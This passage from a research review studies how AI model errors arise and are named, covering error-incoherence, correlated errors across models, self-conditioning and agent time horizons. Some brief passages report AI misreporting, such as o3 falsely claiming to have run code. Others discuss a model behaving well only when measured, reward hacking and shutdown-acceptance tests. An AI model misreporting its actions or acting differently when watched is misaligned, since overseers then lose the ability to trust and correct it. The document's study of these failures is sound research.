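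### What would settle it for frontier models

Researchers could settle much of this by running the re-elicitation test on current frontier models with search turned off, both with and without thinking. They should report how often the right answer appears for each question, not just whether it ever appears.

They would also need to know how often the model would be right by luck. Suppose an obscure athlete really plays handball, and a model says so in 17 percent of attempts. If it says "handball" equally often about invented athletes with similar names, the right answers were probably guesses. If it says so in only 2 percent of those cases, it has learned at least a little about the real athlete. For the original error to count as a misfire, though, the right answer should appear in most attempts.

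The questions should go well beyond Wikipedia to include regional facts and arbitrary details, such as the volume and page numbers of court decisions. If a model can complete a citation when given the surrounding text but not when a lawyer asks for it, better recall could help. If it fails both ways, looking the citation up or declining to answer is safer.

The behavioral tests are fairly cheap. Calderon and colleagues put the cost of fully profiling a frontier model on their benchmark at about $500. But some of the strongest evidence for hidden knowledge comes from answers that a model never produced in 1,000 attempts, and finding those answers required access to its internal states. For closed models, only the developers can run that test or give others the access to run it.

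## Are errors scattered or systematic?

If a model's errors are misfires, they should be scattered when it answers the same question repeatedly. If they come from misgeneralization, they should be consistent, like those of the CoinRun agent that kept running past the coin.

### Bias, variance and voting

Statisticians split the error of repeated answers into two parts. *Bias* is how far the average answer lies from the right one, and *variance* is how widely the answers spread around their average. For squared errors,

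error = bias² + variance

Suppose a model answers the same yes-or-no question many times, and we score each answer 1 if right and 0 if wrong. A model that is right 60 percent of the time has an average score of 0.6. Its bias is 0.4, so its bias² is 0.16, and its variance is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Bias² and variance add up to 0.40, the model's error rate.

Now let five independent answers vote. The majority is right if at least three of them are, and the chance of that is

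10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 0.683

For a model that is right 40 percent of the time, the same vote lowers the chance to 31.7 percent.

| Right on each attempt | Right by majority of five | Bias² | Variance | Variance ÷ error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99.1% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.9 |
| 60% | 68.3% | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.6 |
| 40% | 31.7% | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.4 |
| 10% | 0.9% | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.1 |

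Taking a majority vote over repeated samples strengthens whichever answer the model already favors. Suppose a test has only two-choice questions, and each sampled answer has a 60 percent chance of being correct on half of them and a 40 percent chance on the other half. With 101 independent samples per question, voting raises accuracy to about 98 percent on the first half and lowers it to about 2 percent on the second. The average score is 50 percent with or without voting, so a developer can't use it to predict whether voting will help on a given question.

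When a question has more than two possible answers, voting can produce the right answer even if the model is usually wrong, as long as its wrong answers are scattered. If the right answer comes up 40 percent of the time and three wrong ones come up 20 percent each, the right answer will win a large enough vote. It will lose if a single wrong answer comes up 50 percent of the time.

The fix therefore depends on the kind of error. Developers can reduce variance by sampling more answers or by adding checks that catch slips. To reduce bias, they have to change whatever makes the model favor the wrong answer, such as its training data or reward, or supply a missing fact through retrieval.

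### How *The Hot Mess of AI* measured errors

In January 2026, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used this split to ask how advanced AI systems will fail. One possibility is that they will consistently pursue a goal nobody intended. The other is that they will be a "hot mess" and act in ways that serve no goal at all. The researchers, several of them from Anthropic or its fellowship program, defined *error-incoherence* as

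error-incoherence = total variance ÷ total error

with both totals taken over a whole set of questions. At 0, a model errs the same way every time. At 1, all of its error comes from variation between attempts.

When each attempt either passes or fails, the measure is the chance that a randomly chosen failure would become a success on an independent second try. For a single question, this equals the chance of answering correctly, as the last column of the table shows. If errors are misfires, the value should be well above 0.5, because a reliable process that failed once should usually succeed the next time.

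Hägele and colleagues used three kinds of existing test:

- Multiple-choice questions came from GPQA, which covers graduate-level science, and MMLU, which covers general knowledge.
- Programming tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. The researchers recorded which of each task's unit tests (small automatic checks of the code) the model's solution passed.
- Safety questions asked models about their own inclinations, for example whether they would accept being disconnected.

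They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the open Qwen3 family, all current in summer 2025, and collected at least 30 answers to each question. For the multiple-choice tests, they put ten different sets of worked examples in the prompt and ran each three times, so the variance includes sensitivity to the prompt as well as random sampling. Thirty answers gave stable averages for a whole test, though not necessarily for a single question.

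On multiple-choice questions, the frontier models could give each option a probability. The error was the negative logarithm of the right option's probability. Suppose a question has two options, and a model gives the right one 0.9 in one run and 0.1 in another. Its average error is 1.20. To find the bias, the researchers would take the geometric mean of each option's probabilities and rescale the results to add up to 1, which gives 0.5 for the right option. The bias is then −ln 0.5 = 0.69, and the remaining 0.51 is variance, so the error-incoherence is 0.51/1.20 = 0.42. A model that gives the right option 0.3 both times has the same average error, but all of it is bias. Two other error measures gave qualitatively similar results.

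### Longer reasoning and larger models

Hägele and colleagues' most consistent result was that error-incoherence was higher on questions that a model reasoned about for longer. This held for multiple-choice, programming and safety questions. Open-ended safety questions had no single right answer, so the researchers measured how much the answers differed in meaning, which also generally rose with reasoning length.

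Longer reasoning could just be a sign of harder questions, so the researchers also compared answers to the same question, splitting them at the median reasoning length. Accuracy was similar in the two groups, but error-incoherence was much higher in the group with longer reasoning. The same was true of SWE-bench attempts with more actions.

Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on every group of MMLU questions, and on easy questions their remaining errors were more consistent. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with model size, although the trend was noisy. Increasing size reduced bias at about the same rate on easy and hard questions but reduced variance much more slowly on the hard ones. Google's Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern, while Meta's Llama 3 models did not show the rise on hard MMLU questions.

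The researchers also trained small networks, with 47,000 to 5 million weights, to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks grew, bias fell faster than variance, meaning they learned to aim for the lowest point sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

Averaging answers worked as theory predicts. For an average of E independent answers,

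error = bias² + variance ÷ E

A model that is right 60 percent of the time on a yes-or-no question has an error of 0.40, of which 0.16 is bias and 0.24 is variance. Averaging 32 answers divides the variance by 32, which lowers the error to about 0.17, nearly all of it bias. In a test that drew 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged up to 32 of them, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers averaged, and bias stayed the same. Averaging suits answers better than irreversible actions, such as deleting a database, because an agent can't undo the action and combine it with other attempts.

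### Industrial accidents

Hägele and colleagues inferred that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than steady pursuit of a wrong goal. In their example, an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down.

They concluded that reward hacking and badly chosen training goals deserve relatively more research attention, and constraining a perfect optimizer relatively less. They include badly chosen goals, which cause bias, even though their results emphasize variance, because they distinguish two sources of bias. A model can fail to learn the goal its developers trained it on, or the developers can train it on the wrong goal. Better models should reduce the first kind of bias as well as the variance, but not the second, because a more capable model only gets better at pursuing the wrong goal.

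The argument is sound, but the experiments did little to test it. The researchers believed their own tasks had well-chosen targets, so the results can't show how much error a badly chosen target would cause.

### Objections and a change of name

Critics objected that error-incoherence measures the share of error that comes from variance, not the size of the error. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias² of 0.000001 has an error-incoherence of 99.9 percent, yet it almost always hits its target. A broken program that always prints the same wrong answer scores 0, the score for perfectly consistent failure. One of the researchers accepted the second point and replied to the first that high variance would still be reassuring, because a model's unwanted behavior would be less likely to persist across copies and over time. This holds only if the target is one that people want, because a model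 that reliably hits a harmful target has almost no bias or variance.

Critics also raised the case of a model that behaves well whenever researchers measure it and pursues its own goal elsewhere. The researcher replied that such a model's failures would count as bias. That is true by definition, but the experiments could detect those failures only if the model misbehaved during the tests.

Another objection was that the trend with length is trivial because harder tasks cause more mistakes. But more mistakes don't necessarily mean that variance makes up a larger share of the error. If every success rate on a pass-or-fail test fell from 60 to 40 percent, error-incoherence would fall from 0.6 to 0.4. A subtler version of the objection concerns comparisons between short and long reasoning on the same question. A short argument may support only one or two of the options, while a long one can end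 at any of them, so answers that follow long reasoning would vary more whatever model produced them.

When the study's researchers raised the amount of reasoning models could use, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. Extra reasoning alone is therefore unlikely to cause the incoherence. More plausibly, whatever makes an attempt go wrong also makes it long.

Another criticism was that the measure combines failures with different causes. An agent might lose track of an instruction it read thousands of words earlier, act without looking up something it could easily have checked, or weigh two of its principles wrongly. The critic who raised this also proposed tests for identifying the cause. If repeating the instruction just before the decision prevents the failure, the agent had lost track of it. If offering the agent a chance to ask for more information prevents the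 failure, it had acted without checking. Each cause would need a different fix, and a developer can't tell from the total variance which one to choose.

The original paper called its measure "incoherence". One critic compared the name to those McDermott had mocked fifty years earlier, because readers could mistake a ratio of two error terms for a finding about muddled minds. A member of the team agreed that the word had caused confusion, suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as more precise, and conceded that some of the writing overstated what the results meant for AI safety. The revised versions use "error-incoherence" or "error incoherence", and the revised summary calls the results "a piece of evidence" for the accident view. The dispute over the name led the researchers to narrow their claim, although the experiments had not changed.

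### Different models, same wrong answer

Instead of asking one model five times, a developer can ask five models from different companies. This helps most if the models' errors are independent. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested whether they are, using multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, one covering 71 models and the other 349. For each pair of models, they looked only at the questions both got wrong. On the smaller leaderboard, the two models gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with the third expected if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. On the larger one, they did so 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent by chance.

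Some wrong options are more tempting than others, which could explain part of this agreement. If three wrong options attract 70, 20 and 10 percent of wrong answers, two models that choose independently will agree 54 percent of the time when both are wrong (0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01). Voting can still select the wrong answer in this case, because the wrong votes concentrate on the most tempting option.

Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend in 130 models. They had to correct for accuracy, because two models that are each right 90 percent of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82 percent of questions by chance alone (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). The basic correction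 is

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If the two models agree in this sense on 91 percent of questions, their similarity is 0.09/0.18 = 0.5. Goel and colleagues refined the formula to treat two different wrong answers as a disagreement and to take the models' probabilities into account. They then compared models of similar accuracy from different developers and found that the more capable models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions increased the similarity only slightly, so difficulty probably doesn't explain the trend.

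Shared errors also weaken the common practice of having one model check another. Goel and colleagues had models judge free-text answers without seeing the correct ones. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71 percent of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67 percent of Llama 3.1 70B's. On multiple-choice versions of the same questions, the smaller Qwen model had scored 41 percent and the Llama model 51 percent. All nine judges tended to favor models that resembled them.

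Forecasts show how much correlation can cost. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. If n forecasters have errors of equal size and a correlation of r, averaging their forecasts leaves this fraction of the variance:

(1 + (n − 1)r) ÷ n

Averaging three forecasters with independent errors would leave a third of the error variance, while averaging three whose errors have a correlation of 0.77 leaves 85 percent. Some correlation is unavoidable, because an unexpected event makes every sensible forecast look wrong. The study gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the typical correlation for people, but that range comes from other research, so the comparison is rough.

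These results are compatible with large variance within each model. A model can give several answers to a hard question and still most often give the same wrong one as other models. Extra samples then reduce the variation but don't correct the shared mistake.

### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

The misfire picture also predicts that one error should not make another more likely. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested this with a task that required no outside knowledge and no planning:

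1. They gave the model a list of five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99.
2. In each turn, they named one word, and the model had to add its number to a running total.
3. They replaced the model's earlier answers with a history in which they controlled the share of wrong totals.
4. They measured how often the model got the next addition right, starting from whatever total it had last given.

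Because of the last rule, a wrong total did not automatically make later turns wrong. If the total should have been 30 but the model wrote 35, and the next word was worth 12, then 47 counted as correct.

Accuracy at turn 100 fell as the share of errors in the history rose, an effect Sinha and colleagues call *self-conditioning*. Length alone also hurt smaller models, which did worse at turn 100 than at the start even with a fully correct history. Larger models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 were nearly perfect with a correct history, but errors in the history still lowered their accuracy. Past errors probably lead to more errors because pretraining teaches a model to continue a text as it began, and a text full of mistakes tends to continue with more of them.

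The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering, even when every earlier total was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have trained these models to favor task success over likely continuations. It may also have helped that they no longer saw their earlier reasoning and did not refer back to their earlier answers. If so, the protection might be weaker in work that has to build on earlier text, such as a legal brief.

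For models without such reasoning, removing old turns from the input reduced the problem, but asking the models to check their own answers did not fully solve it. In a separate test of how many additions a model could do in one turn, majority voting helped only slightly. When ChatGPT said that *Varghese* was real, the conversation already contained the invented case, so self-conditioning may have contributed. In that situation, asking in a new conversation is a better check than asking a follow-up question.

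### A half-life for long tasks

If errors were independent and equally likely at every step, long tasks would fail in a predictable way. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed this as a model of data from METR, a nonprofit that tests how long a task AI agents can complete. METR measures a task's length by the time a skilled person needs for it. An agent's 50 percent time horizon, h, is the length at which it succeeds half the time. If the chance of a fatal mistake is the same in every minute of work, then for a task of length t,

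success rate = 0.5^(t/h)

If an agent's success rate falls exponentially with task length, the way radioactive atoms decay over time, an agent with a one-hour horizon (a 50 percent success rate on one-hour tasks) should complete a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks. It should reach an 80 percent success rate on tasks of about 19 minutes, roughly a third of its horizon.

The data did not fit this exactly. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, found that 80 percent horizons were four to six times shorter than 50 percent ones, which would be 10 to 15 minutes for this agent. In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, abandoned the constant rate after Gus Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve:

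success rate = exp(−(t/λ)^k)

Here λ sets the time scale, and k determines whether the failure rate stays constant (k = 1), falls (k < 1) or rises (k > 1) as the task goes on. Hamilton estimated k at about 0.6 for most AI agents and 0.37 for people. Ord concluded that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it gets further into a task.

Zhao (2026) showed in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that a mixture of easy and hard tasks can make an agent's failure rate appear to fall over time, even when it is constant on every task. Suppose that an agent has a 50 percent chance of failing in each hour on half of all tasks, and never fails on the other half. It will complete 75 percent of one-hour tasks, 62.5 percent of two-hour tasks and 56.25 percent of three-hour tasks. The success rate falls by a sixth from one hour to two, but by only a tenth from two hours to three, although the failure rate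 on each task never changes.

Running the same task repeatedly can help distinguish scattered errors from systematic ones. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, call it "certainly wrong" to treat runs as independent once we know the task's length. According to Zhao, they found that 83 percent of METR's sets of runs were unanimous, meaning all successes or all failures, whereas independence predicts about 60 percent. An agent's success therefore depends heavily on the particular task, and less on luck than the independence assumption implies.

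Zhao turned this agreement into a test. If the failure rate is constant within each task, the chance that two runs of a one-hour task both succeed should equal the chance that one run of a two-hour task succeeds. In general, the second task has to be 2^(1/k) times as long as the first for the two chances to be equal. No model's results clearly showed a falling failure rate. In METR's older data, the rate appeared to rise for all five frontier models. In the newer data, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times, and the evidence for a rising rate disappeared when Zhao used only tasks that people had been timed completing.

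A rising rate would fit self-conditioning, but it could also mean that difficulty for an AI grows faster than the time a person needs. The analysis assumes, among other things, that tasks of every length have the same mix of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian also found that tasks barely get harder for AI as human time rises from 2 to 30 minutes, then get steadily harder, so a minute of human work is an inconsistent unit for measuring risk.

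### What survives of the misfire picture

The picture of errors as scattered still fits failures that a model would usually avoid on a second try. Hägele and colleagues found variation on every kind of task, so some failures are probably like this, and retries or votes can reduce them. The picture fits poorly where METR's agents failed the same task every time, or where models from different companies chose the same wrong answer. Its prediction that errors don't cause further errors was wrong for models that answered directly but held for the Qwen3 reasoning models on one simple task.

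Some failures that look systematic may be scattered. If researchers record only passes and failures, an agent that fails a task in ten different ways over ten attempts has the same record as one that writes the same faulty code every time. The two agents need different repairs, because only the second has a single wrong solution to trace and correct. Hägele and colleagues partly avoided this problem on SWE-bench by recording the result of each unit test, but different faults that make the same tests fail still look alike.

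A better experiment would run current frontier models at least 30 times on each task and record whether each attempt failed and what went wrong. Zhao recommends observing the same task at several lengths, for example by stopping it a quarter of the way through, halfway and at the end. This would show how the failure rate changes with length without comparing different tasks. The experiment could also insert a mistake into half of the runs, as Sinha and colleagues did, to see whether it causes more mistakes.

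The results would help developers choose a fix. If most failures occur on tasks that the model usually completes, the misfire metaphor fits those tasks, and retries should help. If the same wrong result keeps recurring, developers should look for a learned rule or a missing fact. If the model nearly always fails but never in the same way, it probably lacks the ability, and neither voting nor patching one particular mistake will supply it.

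## Did the names change what researchers did?

Each framing has its own mitigation agenda, but this doesn't show that the name produced the agenda. Debates about the vocabulary often run together several claims that need different evidence:

- *Names go together with agendas.* To show this, someone has to collect work that uses different names and check whether the fixes differ too.
- *Names cause agendas.* This takes an experiment that changes only the name and checks whether people then choose a different fix.
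- *Names mislead.* To show this, researchers must know the true cause of an error, so that they can tell whether its name draws people toward a false belief or a worse repair.

Whether a name misleads people is a separate question from whether it changes what researchers do. A name that suggested the right fix could lead researchers to pursue it without misleading anyone. Simon Fraser University lists "hallucination" among terms that often divert attention from the specific causes of AI behavior. That claim could be true of newspaper readers even if no researcher ever chose a method because of the word.

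### Crime as a beast or a virus

The best-known experiments on metaphor and judgment concern crime. In *Metaphors We Think With*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) gave 485 students a short report on rising crime in the fictional city of Addison and asked what the city should do. Both versions of the report gave the same crime figures, but half the students read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city, and half that it was a virus infecting the city. Enforcement, such as more police or harsher sentences, made up 74 percent of the proposals in the beast group and 56 percent in the virus group. The rest favored social reform, such as better schools. When the two reports differed by only one word, the enforcement shares were 71 and 54 percent.

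Only 3 percent of the students said the metaphor was the part of the report that influenced them most, and the vast majority said it was the statistics. This fits Schön's view that a metaphor is most powerful when nobody notices it.

The word had this effect only when it described the problem. When participants wrote down a synonym for "beast" or "virus" and then read a report without the metaphor, the two groups gave almost identical answers.

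In another of the experiments, participants chose what to investigate before recommending anything, which is closer to what researchers do. In the beast group, 40 percent wanted to look into the police or the prisons, compared with 22 percent in the virus group. The effect disappeared when the metaphor came at the end of the report instead of the beginning. If AI researchers react the same way, a name should matter most before they have seen any data, and it could influence which data they collect.

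### A smaller effect on a second look

*When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?* (Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers, 2014) repeated the work with several changes. One version of the report called crime a "problem", to show what people chose without either metaphor. Other versions left out phrases that might support the metaphor, such as the city's weakened "defense systems". In two of the four experiments, participants also ranked the policies before reading the report.

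None of the experiments found an effect of the metaphor. The first three had about 250 participants each, too few to detect a small effect reliably, but the fourth had 1,026. In the two experiments that included a ranking beforehand, reading about crime increased support for enforcement whichever word the report used.

Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, replied that the disagreement came from one of the five policies, neighborhood watch programs. Both teams had counted these programs as enforcement, but people's average rating of them had fallen from 59 in the earlier research to 37 in 2014, on a scale from 0 (pure reform) to 100 (pure enforcement). Thibodeau and Boroditsky reclassified the programs as reform and combined data from Steen and colleagues' largest experiment with a new one of their own. In the combined data, 34.0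 percent of the beast group and 29.6 percent of the virus group made enforcement their first choice.

Under the old classification, the same data had shown the opposite effect. A result that reverses when one policy changes category is weak evidence, even if there are good reasons for the change. Thibodeau and Boroditsky's other new experiment is more convincing because it offered only two clear options, more street patrols or better education. Among the 521 participants, 61.0 percent of those who read "beast" chose patrols, compared with 53.4 percent of those who read "virus".

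That gap of 7.6 percentage points is less than half the original 18, although the tasks differed. It is also much smaller than the gap between parties in the same experiment, where 70.7 percent of Republicans and 48.8 percent of Democrats chose patrols. In 2011, Thibodeau and Boroditsky had reported that a single metaphor could make more difference than party.

Brugman, Burgers and Vis (2019) later combined 91 studies with 34,783 participants in a meta-analysis, *Metaphorical framing in political discourse through words vs. concepts*. Burgers had also worked on the failed replications. Across the combined studies, metaphors in political messages did shift beliefs and attitudes, and the shift was larger when a metaphor shaped the whole message than when it appeared only in particular words. For example, a newspaper can treat an election as a race by reporting who is ahead, without using racing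 phrases such as "neck and neck". For AI errors, this suggests that replacing "hallucination" with "confabulation" may matter less than explaining the errors differently.

In a review of such research, Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024), including Thibodeau, call linguistic framing powerful but say its effects "are not inevitable", because people can always reframe an issue for themselves. Researchers have more opportunity to do this than someone who spends a few minutes on a survey, since they may work on a problem for months and can see whether a fix reduces errors. That should weaken the first impression a name gives, unless the name also determines which fixes they try and which tests they build. We can't learn from the crime experiments which of these happens.

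### What 91 papers meant by "hallucination"

Kim and colleagues examined how AI researchers use "hallucination", the most common name for model errors. They collected the 91 text-based papers with the word in their titles from five major conferences between 2021 and 2025. Of these, 35 percent defined a hallucination as a confident or plausible error, 40 percent as any factual error, 21 percent as a departure from a source and 4 percent as an inconsistency within one response.

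Kim and colleagues also report that 77 percent of papers did not distinguish detecting hallucinations from estimating uncertainty. That figure is slightly too high because it includes a few papers that did make the distinction but that the team had already set aside for defining hallucination differently. In their full list of 91 papers, 25 at least acknowledged the distinction, 11 used uncertainty as a stand-in for hallucination, and 55 treated all wrong outputs alike.

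The audit's other main criticism is that researchers add knowledge too early. Kim and colleagues say that 15 percent of the papers concluded that a model needed outside knowledge, and that 11 percent did so without testing whether rephrasing the question removed the error. These figures cover only the papers left after Kim and colleagues filtered by definition and by treatment of uncertainty. In the full list, 48 papers concluded that a model needed new knowledge, a category that includes retraining and partial fixes, and 41 of those had not tested a rephrased question.

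The audit counts a paper as "not tested" even when the question doesn't apply, which makes the problem look more widespread. Many of the 41 papers present benchmarks or datasets, which measure errors and don't try to fix them. *Confabulation: The Surprising Value of Large Language Model Hallucinations* is also among the 41, though a paper about the value of hallucinations has little reason to test the easiest fix for them.

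Every paper in the audit uses the same name, so the audit can't show whether different names are associated with different agendas. But the papers define that name differently. Of the 32 that defined hallucination as a confident error, 11 (34 percent) concluded that the model needed new knowledge, compared with 37 of the other 59 (63 percent). How researchers define the word is therefore associated with the fix they favor. The definition may not have come first, though, since someone who already works on a model's internal signals of confidence has a reason to define hallucination as a confident error.

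The variety of fixes in the audit also counts against a strong effect of the name. "Hallucination" appears in titles alongside retrieval, knowledge editing, abstention and debate. Researchers also arrived at the same method under different names, since some spoke of confabulation and others of guessing, but both groups ended up comparing repeated answers.

### Did the shared name do harm?

Kim and colleagues think loose use of the word "hallucination" causes problems. They tested seven hallucination detectors that rely on uncertainty. The average score was highest, at 0.61, for errors in their "expressed uncertainty" group, which they don't count as hallucinations. It was 0.54 for the errors they call confabulations and 0.43 for those they call semantic illusions. They warn that a detector could look good mainly by flagging answers that already express doubt.

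However, the detectors were given only the original wording. The model may have answered that wording confidently and wrongly, even if it expressed doubt in another attempt. In that case the detector was right to flag the answer. Scores also varied widely between detectors. The warning is reasonable, but the experiment doesn't show that the name led anyone to build a worse detector.

In the same study's survey of 24 first authors of hallucination papers, 23 said that hallucination should be distinguished from uncertainty, but only 4 said that their own work had done so. Nineteen also thought it mattered whether a model lacks a fact or misapplies one it has.

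Twenty-four volunteers are a small sample, and people easily agree with a distinction that a questionnaire has just pointed out. If their answers are accurate, though, they suggest that the word did not keep these authors from seeing the distinction. They still did not build it into their work, so something else probably prevented them. The word may also have influenced them without their noticing, since the students who read about Addison rarely noticed the influence on them.

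Kim and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Pranav Narayanan Venkit and colleagues in which about 40 percent of the researchers surveyed preferred the word "fabrication" to "hallucination". The study also found that the share of papers that explicitly define hallucination had fallen steadily since 2021.

Giving an error a new name does not necessarily change how researchers understand it. In the literature that Maleki and colleagues reviewed, one definition of "confabulation" was a response that sounds plausible but is incorrect, and one definition of "fabrication" was text that is cogent but not necessarily true. These definitions are so similar that a developer who switched from one word to the other would learn nothing about what to build.

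### Other reasons to choose a fix

Benchmarks could explain much of what the audit found. With TriviaQA or SimpleQA, a researcher can calculate an error rate from one answer per question. Sorting the errors by cause takes far more work. Kim and colleagues' re-elicitation test used up to 600 answers per question. A researcher with a deadline might report a single error rate whatever the errors are called.

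Practical constraints also favor some methods. Sampling a few answers and checking whether they agree requires no new training and no access to the model's internal states, so it works on commercial models that outsiders can only query. A small laboratory could choose this method for those reasons alone.

Companies have their own reasons to use retrieval. Lawyers need a document to cite even when the model's answer is correct without one, and they need decisions that courts issued after the model's training ended. Kim and colleagues recommend testing rephrased questions first. This is good advice for an experimenter who has the right answers, but a legal research tool doesn't have them for a new question. If ten rewordings produce three different answers, the tool can't determine which is right, but it can search for a source. A company that goes straight to retrieval may therefore be making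 a sensible product decision rather than following a metaphor.

The fix can also influence the choice of name. A researcher who has already developed a method may put "hallucination" in the paper's title because people search for that word. The name and the fix would then appear together in surveys of the literature, even though the fix came first.

### Fixes that are older than the diagnosis

Researchers did not originally develop retrieval or uncertainty estimation to stop chatbots from hallucinating. In 1999, the Text Retrieval Conference, an American research program, started a contest in which programs answered questions by finding passages in a large collection of news articles. When Patrick Lewis and colleagues introduced the term "retrieval-augmented generation" in 2020, they mentioned that language models can hallucinate, but also that the models are hard to update and that it is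 hard to see where their answers come from.

Abstention is older still. In 1957, the engineer C. K. Chow worked out when a character-recognition machine should decline to name a character rather than risk an error. It should decline when its confidence is too low given how serious a mistake would be. Kalai and colleagues propose penalties for language models based on the same logic. The name "hallucination" and this fix appeared together as early as 1982, when Tait's complaint about "hallucination" came with a call for abstention, but that was 25 years after Chow's work.

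Given these dates, the name can't have given rise to the methods. It could still have brought them money and attention later, especially after ChatGPT made the word familiar. Researchers would struggle to separate that effect from ChatGPT's own using publication history, because ChatGPT gave millions of people a reason to care about false answers at the same time.

A few other names are more likely to have changed research. Smith and colleagues drew directly on brain anatomy when they proposed combining models and having humans check the output, but people had other reasons to do both. New work followed when researchers called adversarial examples "features", but the label came with a striking experiment that may have prompted the work instead.

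### One false report under six names

Different names for the same behavior can lead to different fixes. In April 2025, the research group Transluce reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 often claimed to have run code when it had not. In one conversation, it said it had used a laptop outside ChatGPT. The table gives the cause that each name suggests for such a claim and the fix that follows.

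| Name | Suspected cause | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | The report is not tied to what happened | Check the report against the log of the model's actions |
| Confabulation or guess | The model doesn't know what it did and invents something plausible | Reward it for saying that it can't tell |
| Bullshit | The model produces whatever a competent programmer would say | Trust no report without the log |
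| Lie | The model knows that it ran nothing | Train it to admit this, or build a lie detector |
| Bug | The connection to the code tool failed | Reproduce the failure and repair the connection |
| Misgeneralization | Claims to have run code scored well in training, when a tool was available | Add training tasks without the tool and reward accurate reports |

Checking the log would catch the false report whatever the cause, so a developer could start there without deciding what to call the error. The other fixes can fail if the diagnosis is wrong. Honesty training won't repair a broken connection, and a lie detector may find nothing if the model has no record of its actions.

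Transluce suggested another possible cause. The software discarded o3's reasoning from earlier turns, so when a user asked how o3 had reached a result, that reasoning was no longer in the model's input. This is close to confabulation in the medical sense, because the model fills a gap in its memory. But the term can still be a poor guide to the fix. Researchers who use it have mostly worked on uncertainty and abstention, while the most direct fix here is to keep the earlier reasoning in the input.

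### How to test whether names cause agendas

An experiment with working AI researchers could settle much of this:

1. The experimenters build several small AI systems, each with a known cause of error. One never saw certain facts in training, one learned a wrong rule, and one has a broken search tool.
2. They give every participant the same examples of each system's errors. The instructions call these errors hallucinations, confabulations, bugs or misgeneralizations, chosen at random for each participant. Another group reads a meaningless label, such as McDermott's "G0034".
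3. Each participant picks a first test to run and divides a fixed budget among possible fixes.
4. Participants see the result of their test and may change their budgets.
5. The experimenters compare the budgets across names and record who found the real cause and how long it took.

If participants budget differently for the same system depending on the name they are given, names affect research agendas, at least in the experiment. If a badly fitting name makes participants slower to find the cause than the meaningless label does, the name misleads them. If the differences disappear once participants see a test result, the name affects only their first guess.

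The experiment would need about 660 people per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference as large as the one in Thibodeau and Boroditsky's two-option experiment (61.0 against 53.4 percent). It would need only about 105 per group if the difference were as large as the original one (74 against 56 percent). Showing each participant several names would reduce these numbers but might reveal the purpose of the experiment. In Thibodeau and Boroditsky's *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* (2013), people who compared the two crime metaphors directly could work out which policies each one supported.

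A research funder could run a more realistic version by sending out the same call for proposals with two wordings, one asking for work on "hallucinations" and the other for work on "confident errors". Reviewers who didn't know which wording an applicant had received would then classify the proposed fixes. The funder should assign the wording by university rather than by applicant, because colleagues talk to one another.
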